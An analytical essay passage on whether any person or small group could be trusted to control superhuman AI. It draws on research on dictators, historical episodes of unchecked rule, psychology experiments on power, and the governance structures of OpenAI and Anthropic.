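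Suppose a ruler has $1 billion to spend on keeping power. With a coalition of 500 people, he can give each of them $2 million. With a coalition of 5 million, each would get $200, and he would do better to spend the money on roads, courts or clean water that all of them can use. So the larger the coalition, the more a leader should care about effective public policy. The size of the coalition relative to the selectorate (*W*/*S*) also matters, because a supporter who helps a challenger take power may be left out of the next coalition. If 500 people out of a selectorate of 5 million are enough, that supporter's chance of being included again is roughly one in 10,000, so he will stay loyal for fairly little and the ruler can keep the rest. As Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues write in a related essay, such institutions lead to public welfare in some countries and to cronyism and kleptocracy in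 others.

The evidence for the theory is contested. Critics objected that the original measure of coalition size was crude and overlapped heavily with an existing measure of democracy. When they reran the main tests controlling for democracy, coalition size often had no effect or the opposite of the predicted one. *A new indicator of coalition size* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) introduced a better measure and compared it with eight standard indicators of regime type on 30 measures of government policy. Even with a good measure, it remains unclear whether large coalitions cause good policy or whether something else, such as wealth, causes both.

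Which side is right makes little difference to the question of who could be trusted with superhuman AI. Rulers may behave better because they depend on large coalitions or because they face elections and a free press, but neither would constrain someone who needed no supporters. The theory gives no reason for such a ruler to provide anything to the public, but it doesn't predict that he will refuse, so the outcome would depend on what he wants.

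### How much depends on the person

If the ruler's own wishes matter a lot, a country should change when one ruler replaces another. It's hard to test this by comparing leaders, because a recession can bring down a government and make the next one look good. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office of illness or accident, since the timing of such deaths is unrelated to the economy. Among 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, they found 57 suitable deaths and compared economic growth in the five years before and after each one.

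The test asks whether growth changes more around these deaths than it normally would. The statistic *J* is the ratio of the variation in growth around the deaths to the variation expected from ordinary ups and downs, so *J* would be about 1 if leaders made no difference. If successive leaders are no more alike than chance would make them, the effect of a leader who is one standard deviation better than average is

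$$\theta = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{J-1}{T}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth and *T* is the number of years compared on each side. With *J* = 1.31, σ = 6 percentage points and *T* = 5, θ is about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year.

Nearly all of the effect of leaders on growth came from autocracies. An autocrat who was one standard deviation better raised growth by 2.1 percentage points a year, enough to make a country about 23% richer after a decade than it would otherwise have been. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Among autocrats, the effect was strong in countries without political parties and absent in those with them, although the groups are small. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% a year afterwards.

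After an autocrat died, growth rose by an average of only 0.4 percentage points a year, much less than the 2.1-point difference that a better or worse autocrat made. Most of the autocrats who died presumably had autocratic successors, so this can't show whether autocracy is worse than democracy. It does suggest that when rulers face fewer constraints, outcomes depend more on who happens to rule. Jones and Olken also looked for signs that power corrupts over time. If it did, the death of a long-serving leader should have helped more than the death of a new one, but neither tenure nor age predicted the change in growth. This counts against the idea that rulers steadily get worse, at least as managers of an economy. But a ruler can become crueller while the economy grows, and Jones and Olken's sample included too few wars for them to conclude much about violence.

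### How dictators lose power

Dictators usually have most reason to fear insiders, meaning members of their inner circle, government or security forces. Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and established how 303 of them lost power. Insiders removed 205, or about two-thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16. The count leaves out dictators who died naturally or left by the rules, so the two-thirds figure doesn't apply to all dictators.

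Most dictators share power with their allies, restrained somewhat by the fear that the allies will replace them if they try to take it all. But sometimes an ally hesitates because he isn't sure a revolt would succeed, and the dictator gets a little stronger. After several such episodes, the allies may no longer be able to stop him. Svolik calls dictators who reach this point established autocrats, and expects them to be rare but to keep appearing. They tend to last a long time. Stalin ruled until he died of a stroke, and Saddam Hussein ruled until a foreign invasion removed him.

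China offers a rough before-and-after comparison. Historians whom Svolik cites say that Mao listened to others in the system before 1958 and overrode them afterward. The famine to which Rummel attributes 38 million deaths began that year. The Soviet case fits less well, because millions starved in the famine of 1932–33, before the purges of the late 1930s made Stalin invulnerable to his colleagues. They could still, in principle, have removed him during the famine, but they mostly supported the policy and so did not act as a check on him.

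Even established autocrats depended on other people. Mao needed millions of local officials to collect grain, and Stalin needed guards for his camps. The change in Mao suggests that a ruler who didn't need other people would be even more dangerous, but this is an extrapolation, since every ruler in the data did need them.

### Rule by a company and by one owner

The English East India Company, a trading firm with its own army, governed a large part of India for a century. In 1757 it defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey and replaced him with a more compliant one. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. Until 1772 the local ruler's officials remained nominally responsible for justice and order, so the Company received the revenue without taking on most of the duties of government.

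When the rains failed and famine followed in 1769–70, the East India Company gave little relief and continued to demand its taxes. Warren Hastings, who became governor soon afterwards, reported to London in 1772 that at least a third of Bengal's inhabitants had died, and that the Company had collected more tax in 1771 than in 1768, before the famine. A third would be around ten million people, although some modern historians think far fewer died.

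The East India Company's directors didn't intend to starve anyone. They wanted revenue, their agents in Bengal wanted private fortunes, and Bengalis could neither vote them out nor switch to another government. Parliament eventually intervened, partly because the Company needed a loan. The Regulating Act of 1773 gave ministers some supervision over the Company, and an act of 1784 gave them much more, but the Company kept governing until the British state replaced it in 1858, after a major rebellion. Parliament could impose these changes because it was stronger than the Company, but a government that depended on a company's AI might not be stronger than that company.

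Leopold II of Belgium is an even closer comparison, because he ruled two countries at once. In Belgium he was a constitutional king who could do little without ministers answerable to parliament. From 1885 he was also the personal owner of the Congo Free State in central Africa, which he never visited and where he answered to nobody. His agents and the companies he gave concessions to demanded quotas of wild rubber from villages, took women hostage until the men delivered it, and sent soldiers against those who refused. The soldiers sometimes cut off hands to prove that they had not wasted their bullets. Some estimates of the fall in population reach ten million, but nobody had taken a census, so the figure is very uncertain.

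Belgium's parliament, meanwhile, extended the vote to nearly all adult men in 1893. Leopold's character was presumably the same in both places, so something else must explain why his Belgian subjects fared better than the Congolese. The most obvious explanation is that Belgians could resist him and the Congolese mostly couldn't. But Leopold and his agents also held racist views of Africans, and the rubber was in the Congo. We can't separate these causes by comparing Belgium with the Congo, but the comparison does show that decent conduct under supervision is a poor guide to conduct without it.

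Outsiders took nearly twenty years to end Leopold's rule over the Congo. Edmund Morel, a clerk at a shipping company, noticed that ships arrived from the Congo full of rubber and went back with guns and ammunition instead of goods to pay for it. He concluded that the labour was forced. Roger Casement, a British consul, collected testimony in the Congo and reported on it in 1904. Under pressure from abroad, the Belgian state took over the territory in 1908, but Leopold had much of the archive burned first. The campaign would have had little leverage or evidence if Leopold had not depended on foreign recognition and on ships that outsiders could watch.

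### People who gave up power

The best-known counterexample is George Washington. In March 1783, unpaid officers of his army at Newburgh were discussing whether to defy Congress, and he talked them out of it. That December, with the war over, he returned his commission to Congress and went home. He later served two terms as president and declined to seek a third, although the Constitution did not then limit the number of terms.

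Rulers have also given up power in less promising systems. Meng's *Constraining Dictatorship* opens by comparing Tanzania and Guinea, which seemed to be on the same path to durable authoritarian rule after independence. Guinea's founding president, Sékou Touré, ruled through violent purges until he died in 1984, and the army seized power within days. Tanzania's Julius Nyerere, whose government had forced millions of people to move into planned villages, peacefully handed the presidency to a successor in 1985. In Bhutan, King Jigme Singye Wangchuck moved the country towards parliamentary government even though many of his subjects wanted him to keep ruling, and abdicated in 2006. The Roman dictator Sulla also resigned, but only after publishing lists of his enemies and having them killed.

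Some people can clearly be trusted with a lot of power, but it's much harder to say how many. Historians write about generals who seized power and about a few who famously refused it. They write less about the many who could perhaps have tried to seize it and never did, so nobody can reliably calculate how often people show restraint. Rulers are also a selected group. Someone who would use power gently may be less willing to fight for it, so the record of successful dictators probably makes people in general look worse than they are. But those who compete to control superhuman AI would also be selected, quite possibly in a similar way.

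Hereditary rulers are a partial exception, since they don't have to seek power. Svolik opens his book with Bashar al-Assad, who had been an eye doctor in London with no political career. His father had groomed an older brother to rule Syria, and Bashar became the heir only because that brother died in a car accident in 1994. He had shown no sign of wanting to be a dictator, but after protests began in 2011, his government killed people on an enormous scale. His regime rested on a religious minority that feared what would follow if it lost, which is one of the risk factors in Harff's research, so his personality may explain only part of the killing.

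Control of superhuman AI may be harder to give up than an ordinary office. Washington could retire to his farm because the next government had neither the wish nor the power to do him much harm. If the next person to control the AI could do anything, whoever handed it over would be staking his life on that person's goodwill. He could avoid this by limiting the system before handing it over, or by dividing control, but he would have to do so while he still had the power and no one could make him.

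### The American nuclear monopoly

In a column carried by Arab News, the economist Kaushik Basu points out that the only wartime use of atomic bombs came during the American monopoly of 1945–49. Restraint took hold only once the Soviet Union, and later other countries, had them too. He thinks the same may apply to AI, and that the United States therefore has no reason to rush ahead even if it can't reach a global agreement with China.

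People who are more optimistic about a monopoly can point out, as Bostrom does, that the United States did not use its atomic monopoly to rule the world. It brought most of its troops home and, through the Baruch Plan, offered to put atomic energy under international control, though on terms that the Soviet Union rejected. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, President Truman supplied the city by air. Some prominent people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, had argued for using the threat of war to make the Soviet Union accept international control, but Truman did not do this.

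Basu's reading rests on two bombs dropped three days apart at the end of a world war. The United States kept its monopoly for another four years without using the bomb again, which would be surprising if monopoly were enough to make use likely. In the Korean War, it had hundreds of bombs against a handful on the Soviet side and still didn't use them. Deterrence can hardly be the only reason. Some American leaders had come to see the bomb as unlike other weapons, and allies strongly opposed its use.

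A bigger problem for the optimistic reading is that the United States may not have been able to do much more than it did. It had only a dozen or so atomic bombs in 1946 and 1947. The Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response to an attack, and American voters wanted their sons home. Leaders also expected the monopoly to end, so they had to think about how an enemy might treat them later. We can't tell whether they would have resisted temptation, because they never had a chance at world domination that required little sacrifice and was likely to succeed. The case does show that an elected government held a dangerous lead for four years without using it for conquest, which is somewhat reassuring about elected governments whose voters and allies can still object.

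### The succession problem

A trustworthy holder of power will eventually die or retire. Meng quotes the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who called a system that depends on one individual the simplest and least stable kind. Rome was unusually well governed between 96 and 180, when emperors without surviving sons adopted capable successors. Then Marcus Aurelius left the empire to his son Commodus, whose rule was disastrous.

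Suppose each holder has a chance *p* of seriously abusing the power, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* holders does so is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

With a 10% chance for each, ten successive holders give 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

| Chance of abuse per holder | 5 holders | 10 holders | 20 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
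| 25% | 76% | 94% | >99% |

The 10% is an illustration, and the assumption of independence could be wrong in either direction. Good holders may choose good successors. In the extreme case where the first holder's character determines everyone else's, the overall chance stays at 10% however many follow. But a struggle for the succession may favour ruthless people, and then *p* would rise over time. Jones and Olken's data don't resolve this, because they don't show how alike successive leaders are.

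In ordinary politics, a better ruler often follows a bad one, as happened after Mao. A holder of superhuman AI might be able to prevent that by choosing every later holder or by giving the system permanent instructions. The formula would still give the chance that abuse occurs, but after the first abusive holder there might never be a better one. A holder could instead use AI to live for centuries, which would reduce the number of successions but make everyone depend on one person's character staying the same for all that time.

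Ten simultaneous holders would have the same 65% chance of including at least one abuser, but the others could resist. This is the main advantage of dividing power over passing it down a line of carefully chosen individuals. Keeping the total risk below 10% over ten successive holders would require each to have a chance of abuse of about 1% or less. Nobody knows how to measure character that precisely, especially before the person has held the power.

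## Experiments on what power does to people

At least three explanations fit the record of rulers who behaved badly when nobody could check them. Power may corrupt, making ordinary people behave worse. It may reveal character by letting people do what they already wanted to. Or it may attract people who are likely to abuse it.

The choice of who should control superhuman AI depends a good deal on which explanation is right. If power reveals character, a good enough test of character would identify someone safe to hold it. If power corrupts nearly everyone, no such test would help. If the problem is mostly that the wrong people seek power, a citizen picked by lottery might be safer than anyone who wanted the job.

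Psychologists can separate these explanations better than historians can, because they can assign power at random. If they also measure people's character beforehand, they can see whether power changes some people more than others.

### Ordinary people given power

In 1972 David Kipnis had 28 business students manage workers they couldn't see, and gave half of the students the power to transfer workers or change their pay. The workers were fictional, and every manager received the same output. *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) reports that managers with these powers relied on persuasion in only 32 of 198 attempts to influence a worker. The other managers used persuasion every time, but they had no other means, so this comparison is weak evidence about whether power corrupts.

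In Kipnis's experiment, managers with power also rated the same work lower and were less likely to think that workers were trying hard of their own accord. Only 35% of them wanted to meet a worker for coffee, against 79% of the managers without power. But with 14 managers in each group, that difference was about six people. MacLellan searched the literature and asked specialists, but found no published replication in four decades. In his own pilot for an undergraduate thesis, managers with power used it in about one in sixteen attempts to influence workers. He observed only 28 attempts, which is too few to overturn Kipnis's result but enough to show that it needs repeating.

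A larger experiment, with around 300 students, had results consistent with Kipnis's. Researchers at the University of Colorado made some students managers and others assistants in a mock hiring task, and gave students different roles in a game. CU Boulder's *More power leads to more dehumanization, says CU-Boulder study* (2013) reports that those with more power were more inclined to see others as less than fully human. Ambition can't explain the difference, since chance decided who got the power.

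Much of the later research asked people to remember having power instead of giving them any. In the best-known example, published in 2006, Adam Galinsky and colleagues had 57 students write about a time when they had power over someone, or when someone had power over them, and then draw a capital E on their own foreheads. In the high-power group, 33% drew an E that read correctly to themselves but backwards to everyone else, compared with 12% in the low-power group. Galinsky took this as a sign that power makes people worse at seeing things from another's point of view.

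This result has not held up well. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017) repeated the test in person and online in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1* and got an overall odds ratio of 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.33). The interval includes 1, which means no effect, so they had no clear evidence of an effect. Another of the 2006 experiments asked people whether a colleague would notice the sarcasm in a message. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a failed attempt to repeat Galinsky's work with nearly 3,000 people. The effect fell from 0.77 standard deviations to 0.03. A related finding about power and empathy also failed to replicate in 2025 with 265 participants, according to FORRT's *Narrowing down to open up for other people's concerns*.

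Lammers et al. defend the method, arguing that remembering power affects people when the memory comes to mind easily, and that groups may differ in how easily it does. That could explain some failures. But Sturm and Antonakis (2014) raise the more basic objection in *Interpersonal Power* that remembering power isn't the same as having it. Participants may also guess what the experimenter hopes to see.

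In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues avoided both problems by giving leaders real control over real money. Leaders could choose payouts that helped the whole group or ones that enriched themselves at the group's expense. Every 5 units a leader gained this way cost the followers 6. Leaders with more power had more followers and more payout options.

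Bendahan and colleagues also set out why power might have an effect. Suppose a leader starts with *L* and gains *g* for each unit *x* that he takes, and that people accept his taking up to *n*. Each unit beyond *n* makes him feel bad by an amount *c*, which they assume is smaller when his power *p* is greater. His satisfaction is then

$$U(x) = L + gx - c(p)\max(x-n,\,0)$$

He takes more than people accept only if *g* is larger than *c*(*p*). So power could corrupt someone without making him greedier, by making it less unpleasant to break the rules.

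In the first experiment, with 478 people, having more followers and having more options each made leaders more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense. The second followed 240 people over repeated decisions. Participants first said what a responsible leader ought to do, and leaders with more power were more likely to violate their own standard. This is the strongest laboratory evidence that power corrupts. The second experiment partly repeats the first, but the same team ran both.

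Some evidence also comes from real workplaces. Foulk's *Being the boss* describes an experiment with 108 managers over ten working days. On half the days, the managers did an exercise designed to make them feel powerful. They reported more abusive behaviour towards others on those days, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why being in charge could be making you worse at your job* (2018). Each manager was compared with himself or herself, so differences in personality can't explain this. But the managers were reporting on themselves, and their actual authority didn't change from day to day.

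### The Stanford prison experiment

For decades the most famous evidence on power was Philip Zimbardo's 1971 experiment. He randomly assigned healthy students to act as guards or prisoners in a basement at Stanford University. The guards forced prisoners to do push-ups, restricted their use of the toilet and made them sleep on concrete. Zimbardo stopped the planned two-week experiment after six days. He concluded that the situation had turned ordinary young men into cruel guards.

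Thibault Le Texier went through the archives and interviewed 15 participants for *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019). He found that the guards had received precise instructions on how to treat prisoners and had not been told that they were subjects too, so they could reasonably have thought their job was to help the researchers get results. Zimbardo's team had also collected data in an incomplete and biased way, and the participants were almost always aware that they were in an experiment. The experiment therefore can't show what people do with power when left to themselves, though it may show something about how they follow an authority who wants them to be harsh.

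Randomly dividing the volunteers into guards and prisoners didn't remove all selection. Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland tested this in 2007 by advertising for volunteers for a study, with and without the words "of prison life". The prison version attracted people who scored higher on aggression, narcissism and authoritarianism and lower on empathy. Not all of Zimbardo's guards were cruel, and Scientific American's *An Important but Rarely Discussed Lesson of the Stanford Prison Experiment* concludes from this that power doesn't corrupt everyone equally.

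### Does power reveal character?

To look for people whom power doesn't harm, Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012) measured moral identity, meaning how much being caring, fair and honest matters to a person's sense of self. Some of their 102 students then wrote about feeling powerful, and others about an ordinary day. Each student could take up to 10 points from a shared pool of 500. Taking more points improved a student's chance in a lottery, but if the group took too many, nobody would win anything.

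Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points however strong their moral identity was. Among those who had written about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one about 5.5. So power seems to have made some people greedier and others more generous. Similarly, in an older experiment that MacLellan summarises, people who think of relationships as exchanges used power to give absent partners more of the work, while people who feel responsible for others took on more themselves.

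These results are encouraging, but DeCelles relied on the same recall method that has done badly in replications. When Bendahan and colleagues gave leaders real power, those who scored as honest on a personality questionnaire behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power afterwards. Someone choosing a leader using that questionnaire and a short trial would have been too optimistic about the leader's later behavior.

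Testosterone was a better predictor. The most corrupt leaders in that experiment were those who had high power and whose testosterone was already high before it began. Mead et al. (2018) followed this up by telling each of 206 people that they had the best leadership score, but making only half of them the boss of a group task. University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* argues that power makes some people feel more entitled, and that people who feel entitled are readier to misuse it. Corruption and character are therefore compatible explanations, because power can change a person, and the person's character or biology can affect how much.

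Nobody has shown that a saliva sample or a questionnaire can identify a person who can be trusted with power. These measures predict differences between groups, and many people with high testosterone behave well. A candidate for control of superhuman AI would also have a strong incentive to give whatever answers made them look safe.

### Who gets power

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argue that malevolent people are more likely than others to reach high office. By malevolent they mean having high levels of traits such as psychopathy, narcissism, sadism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). Someone with these traits may want power more than others do and be willing to lie, intimidate or kill to get it. Althaus and Baumann cite Hitler, Stalin and Mao, and worry that advanced technology could make the next such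 ruler impossible to remove.

The evidence from dictators is suggestive, but it relies on diagnosing people from biographies after their crimes are known. Evidence from companies is more systematic and less dramatic. In 2010 Paul Babiak and colleagues assessed 203 corporate professionals whose companies had chosen them for management training. About 4% met a common threshold for psychopathy, several times the share in the general population, but that was only eight people. A 2019 review by Karen Landay and colleagues combined many studies and found that people with psychopathic tendencies were only slightly more likely to become leaders.

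Even a slight advantage can matter if it recurs at every promotion. Let *b* be the share of malevolent people in the population, and suppose each is *r* times as likely as anyone else to pass each of *m* stages on the way to the top. Their share at the top is

$$s = \frac{br^m}{1-b+br^m}$$

If *b* is 1% and there are five stages, an advantage of 1.5 at each stage gives about 7%, and an advantage of 2 gives about 24%. These inputs are only illustrations. The advantage could be below 1 at some stages, because voters, boards and colleagues often promote people they trust.

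Seth Herd, a writer on AI alignment, holds roughly this view. In *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, a written debate with the pseudonymous cousin_it, he guesses that fewer than 1% of people are sadistic towards most others. He accepts that such people are overrepresented among the powerful, but adds that ruthlessness often fails and that many leaders rise because they seem cooperative.

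### From the laboratory to control of the world

Being in charge of three strangers for an hour gives someone far less power than controlling a superintelligence would. Bendahan and colleagues suggest that if power has an effect even when the stakes are low, the effect must be strong. But low stakes may also make people more selfish, because taking a few dollars from a stranger does little harm. Someone who would do that might be horrified at the thought of starving a province. With higher stakes, the prize is more tempting but the harm is more obvious, so it isn't clear whether people would behave better or worse.

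Other differences make laboratory results too reassuring. Participants know that a researcher will see their choices, and they return to ordinary life the same afternoon. They don't have to justify earlier crimes, and they aren't surrounded by flatterers. Experiments also measure average effects across many people, while the fate of a world with one ruler would depend on that ruler alone. If power badly corrupted one person in twenty, most experiments would show a small average effect, but one such person could ruin the world if they became its ruler.

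So the experiments make it plausible that power by itself can worsen the behaviour of ordinary people. We can't use them to estimate how likely a particular holder of superhuman AI would be to abuse it, and they provide almost no evidence about how that person would change over decades.

### Would secure power make people better?

That last gap leaves room for an optimistic argument. Herd thinks that most people feel more goodwill than ill will towards others, and that how they act depends largely on their circumstances. Past rulers' circumstances were terrible because they had rivals, and many faced torture or death, along with their families, if they lost power. A person with a loyal superintelligence and no rivals would have nothing to fear. They could make everyone else rich at almost no cost to themselves and ask an extremely well-informed adviser for the truth. Herd expects such a person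 to behave better and gradually become better, and writes that secure power "probably purifies".

Some experiments support this. Nathanael Fast and Serena Chen reported in 2009 that people with power became more aggressive mainly when they also felt incompetent, and that reassuring them about their worth removed the effect. *Power corrupts, but control doesn’t* links aggression and exploitation to power over others, as distinct from control over one's own life. A ruler who felt secure might therefore behave better than a frightened one. But this ruler would have unlimited power as well as unlimited control, and the research gives no reason to think that the effect of control would outweigh the effect of power.

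The money games test more directly whether threats are the cause. Followers couldn't overthrow or punish their leader, yet leaders with more power still behaved worse. So people can abuse power even when no one threatens them. Herd could answer that the leaders still wanted the money, while someone with a superintelligence would have more than they could ever spend. In the formula above, *g* would then be close to zero, so they would have no reason to take anything from anyone.

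That answer works well for money, but less well for things a machine can't make more of, such as being admired more than anyone else or seeing everyone follow one religion. A commenter on the debate pointed out that many people who are already physically safe still worry about what others think of them. Herd agreed that this was a concern, though he expects a ruler who wants to be liked to try giving people what they want.

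His opponent, cousin_it, doubts that abundance would save people a ruler has no use for. The early United States didn't need Native Americans' labour, and this did not protect them. The comparison is imperfect, since settlers wanted their land and a ruler with the resources of space might not need anyone's land. But a ruler could also decide to replace people with creatures he liked better, and the people would have no way to object.

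An honest adviser would help only a ruler who was willing to listen. Cousin_it thinks that rulers have always wanted yes-men and will want a yes-man AI, which would let them drift into their own version of reality. Their principles might drift too. In an experiment quoted in *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, Aldo Rustichini and Marie Claire Villeval asked people what would be fair in several money games, had them play a week later, and then asked again. People changed their principles to suit the roles they had played and the choices they had made. A ruler who reflected for centuries might likewise change his principles to justify what he had already done.

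Comfort may not lead to much reflection. Another commenter compared the ruler to a three-year-old who gets everything he asks for and faces only the difficulties he requests. Such a child probably wouldn't grow into a wise adult. Herd replied that the ruler wouldn't need to become wise, because someone with slightly more goodwill than malice could just tell the AI to make people's lives better.

Herd is right that the crimes of insecure rulers are imperfect evidence about a secure one. But Mao's case is at least a little evidence against him, since Mao was safer from his colleagues than most dictators when the great famine began. Herd himself puts the chance of a truly horrible outcome at 1% to 10% if one of the people most likely to gain control does so. He would prefer that nobody build such a system yet, and favours a single ruler mainly because he thinks giving everyone an AI able to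 invent new weapons would be worse.

### What a kind ruler would leave out

Even if Herd is right and the ruler turns out to be kind, the future would still reflect one person's idea of what is worth having. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* tries to estimate how much value the future could lose as a result, and how many people would have to share power to avoid that loss.

Its simplest model has three kinds of powerful people. "Bodhisattvas" have the right values and devote most of their resources to them. Rivals want the same resources for something incompatible. Everyone else is easygoing. They may want the whole Milky Way filled with flourishing people, and they compete for nearby galaxies too, but they care little about the rest of the universe, so the resources further out go to the bodhisattvas and rivals. With *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals, the world achieves a fraction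 *B*/(*B* + *R*) of its potential value. If they make up shares *p* and *q* of the population and *N* people chosen at random hold power, the expected fraction is

$$E = \frac{p}{p+q}\left[1-(1-p-q)^N\right]$$

If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, this gives:

| People who hold power | Expected share of potential value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
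| 10,000 | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% |

A kind but easygoing ruler scores zero, even if everyone alive is happy. Many readers will find this a strange way to judge a ruler, and it depends on the view that distant galaxies full of flourishing beings matter enormously. The share of bodhisattvas is also very uncertain. Forethought's estimates range from one person in four to one in a million, and at one in four a single ruler would do much better.

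Some benefits of sharing power don't require anyone to be unusually moral. People may each care mostly about their own projects but also care a little about something they all value. If someone values a dollar spent on the common good at a thousandth of a dollar spent on his own project, he won't pay for it alone. But if 1,000 such people agree to contribute a dollar each, they all break even, and with more than 1,000 they all gain. Powerful people with different views can also argue with each other as equals, while flatterers and dependants can't safely argue with a ruler. Forethought thinks that going from one ruler to between 10 and 100 would bring most of the benefit of such argument.

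Adding people is also risky, because one of them might be willing and able to destroy everything. When Forethought includes this danger, adding people stops helping at around 10,000. It estimates, from these considerations alone, that between 10,000 and a million people should hold power. These numbers are guesses, but all are far larger than the handful of people who would rule after a coup. Forethought also assumes that the people in power differ from each other as much as randomly chosen humans do. A hundred executives and engineers from the same company would probably add much less than a hundred randomly chosen people.

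## What AI developers have promised and done

If superhuman AI arrives soon, the heads of a few companies, and perhaps the governments above them, will be best placed to control it. The company heads have made public promises about AI for over ten years, and events have tested several of them.

### OpenAI's founders and the fear of one person in control

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. They promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They founded it partly because they feared that Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's DeepMind, would build AGI first and control it alone.

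By 2017 OpenAI's founders had decided that they needed billions of dollars for compute, and they began negotiating over a for-profit company. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted to own a majority of the shares, control the board initially and be chief executive. That September, Brockman and Sutskever emailed him and Altman to object that the plan gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want this, but they thought the negotiations had shown how much control mattered to him. They also asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive. Musk broke off the talks, and he left the board in February 2018.

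These emails are unusually good evidence because the founders weren't writing for the public. The emails were released only years later, during Musk's litigation. Within two years of starting an organisation meant to prevent an AGI dictatorship, the founders suspected each other of wanting too much power. Brockman and Sutskever could resist Musk because he needed researchers as much as they needed his money.

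In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". It also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with good values that came close to AGI first. But OpenAI decides whether a rival meets those conditions, so it would be hard for anyone to show that the company had broken this promise.

### The board that dismissed Altman

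In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and left the nonprofit's board in charge. The board could dismiss the chief executive and had no duty to maximise profit. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and gave few details. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. A law firm that later reviewed the events for OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety, and found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

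The episode showed that the board's formal power mattered much less than the support of staff and investors, though it doesn't settle whether Altman deserved to be removed. The staff could decide the outcome because OpenAI couldn't run without them. If AI did most of the research, the advantage in a dispute like this would go to whoever commanded the AI systems, more likely the chief executive than the board.

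In late 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after objections from former employees and talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In a revised restructuring in October 2025, the business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can still appoint and remove the directors and owns about a quarter of the shares. The restructuring also removed the caps on investors' returns. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had investigated for a year and a half and won concessions, including a commitment from OpenAI to prioritise safety. About a year later he sued both the company and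 the foundation over safety.

Musk had meanwhile asked a court to find that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its original purpose. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years and accused Altman and his deputy of turning to moneymaking behind his back. In May 2026 an advisory jury of nine took two hours to decide that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed. She said substantial evidence supported that finding, Fortune (2026) reports. Musk, whose own company xAI competes with OpenAI, called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. He is right on this point, because the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI broke its founding promise.

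### Anthropic's trust and who can override it

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They tried to build a stronger check on themselves, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They hold a special share that lets them elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, so they would have to choose directors willing to do it.

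The founders have their own special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose. Each founder gets one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If they decide by simple majority, four of them can outvote all the public investors combined.

The trust has not always had a working majority on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the trust had four board seats and shareholders had three, but one of the trust's seats was empty. That left three directors on each side, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. He and his sister Daniela, the company's president, held two of the three shareholder seats. The trust could have gained a working majority by filling its empty seat.

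Before Anthropic went public, loops found nothing in its charter that let shareholders override the trust without the trust's consent, but guessed that the trust agreement, which isn't public, contained such a mechanism. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the later stock-market filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the founders to largely run the company until enough of them leave, after which the trust would take over. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

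So the trust can restrain Amodei if he falls out with his colleagues, but it's much weaker against founders and staff who agree with each other. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive. Anthropic's employees may be more worried about safety, but many of them now own shares in the company, which expected to be worth $1.5 trillion when it went public, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so under Delaware law shareholders with large enough stakes can sue if its directors ignore its public purpose, but the general public can't.

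As far as outsiders know, the trust has never tried to overrule Amodei. Its power is therefore untested, as the OpenAI board's was before November 2023.

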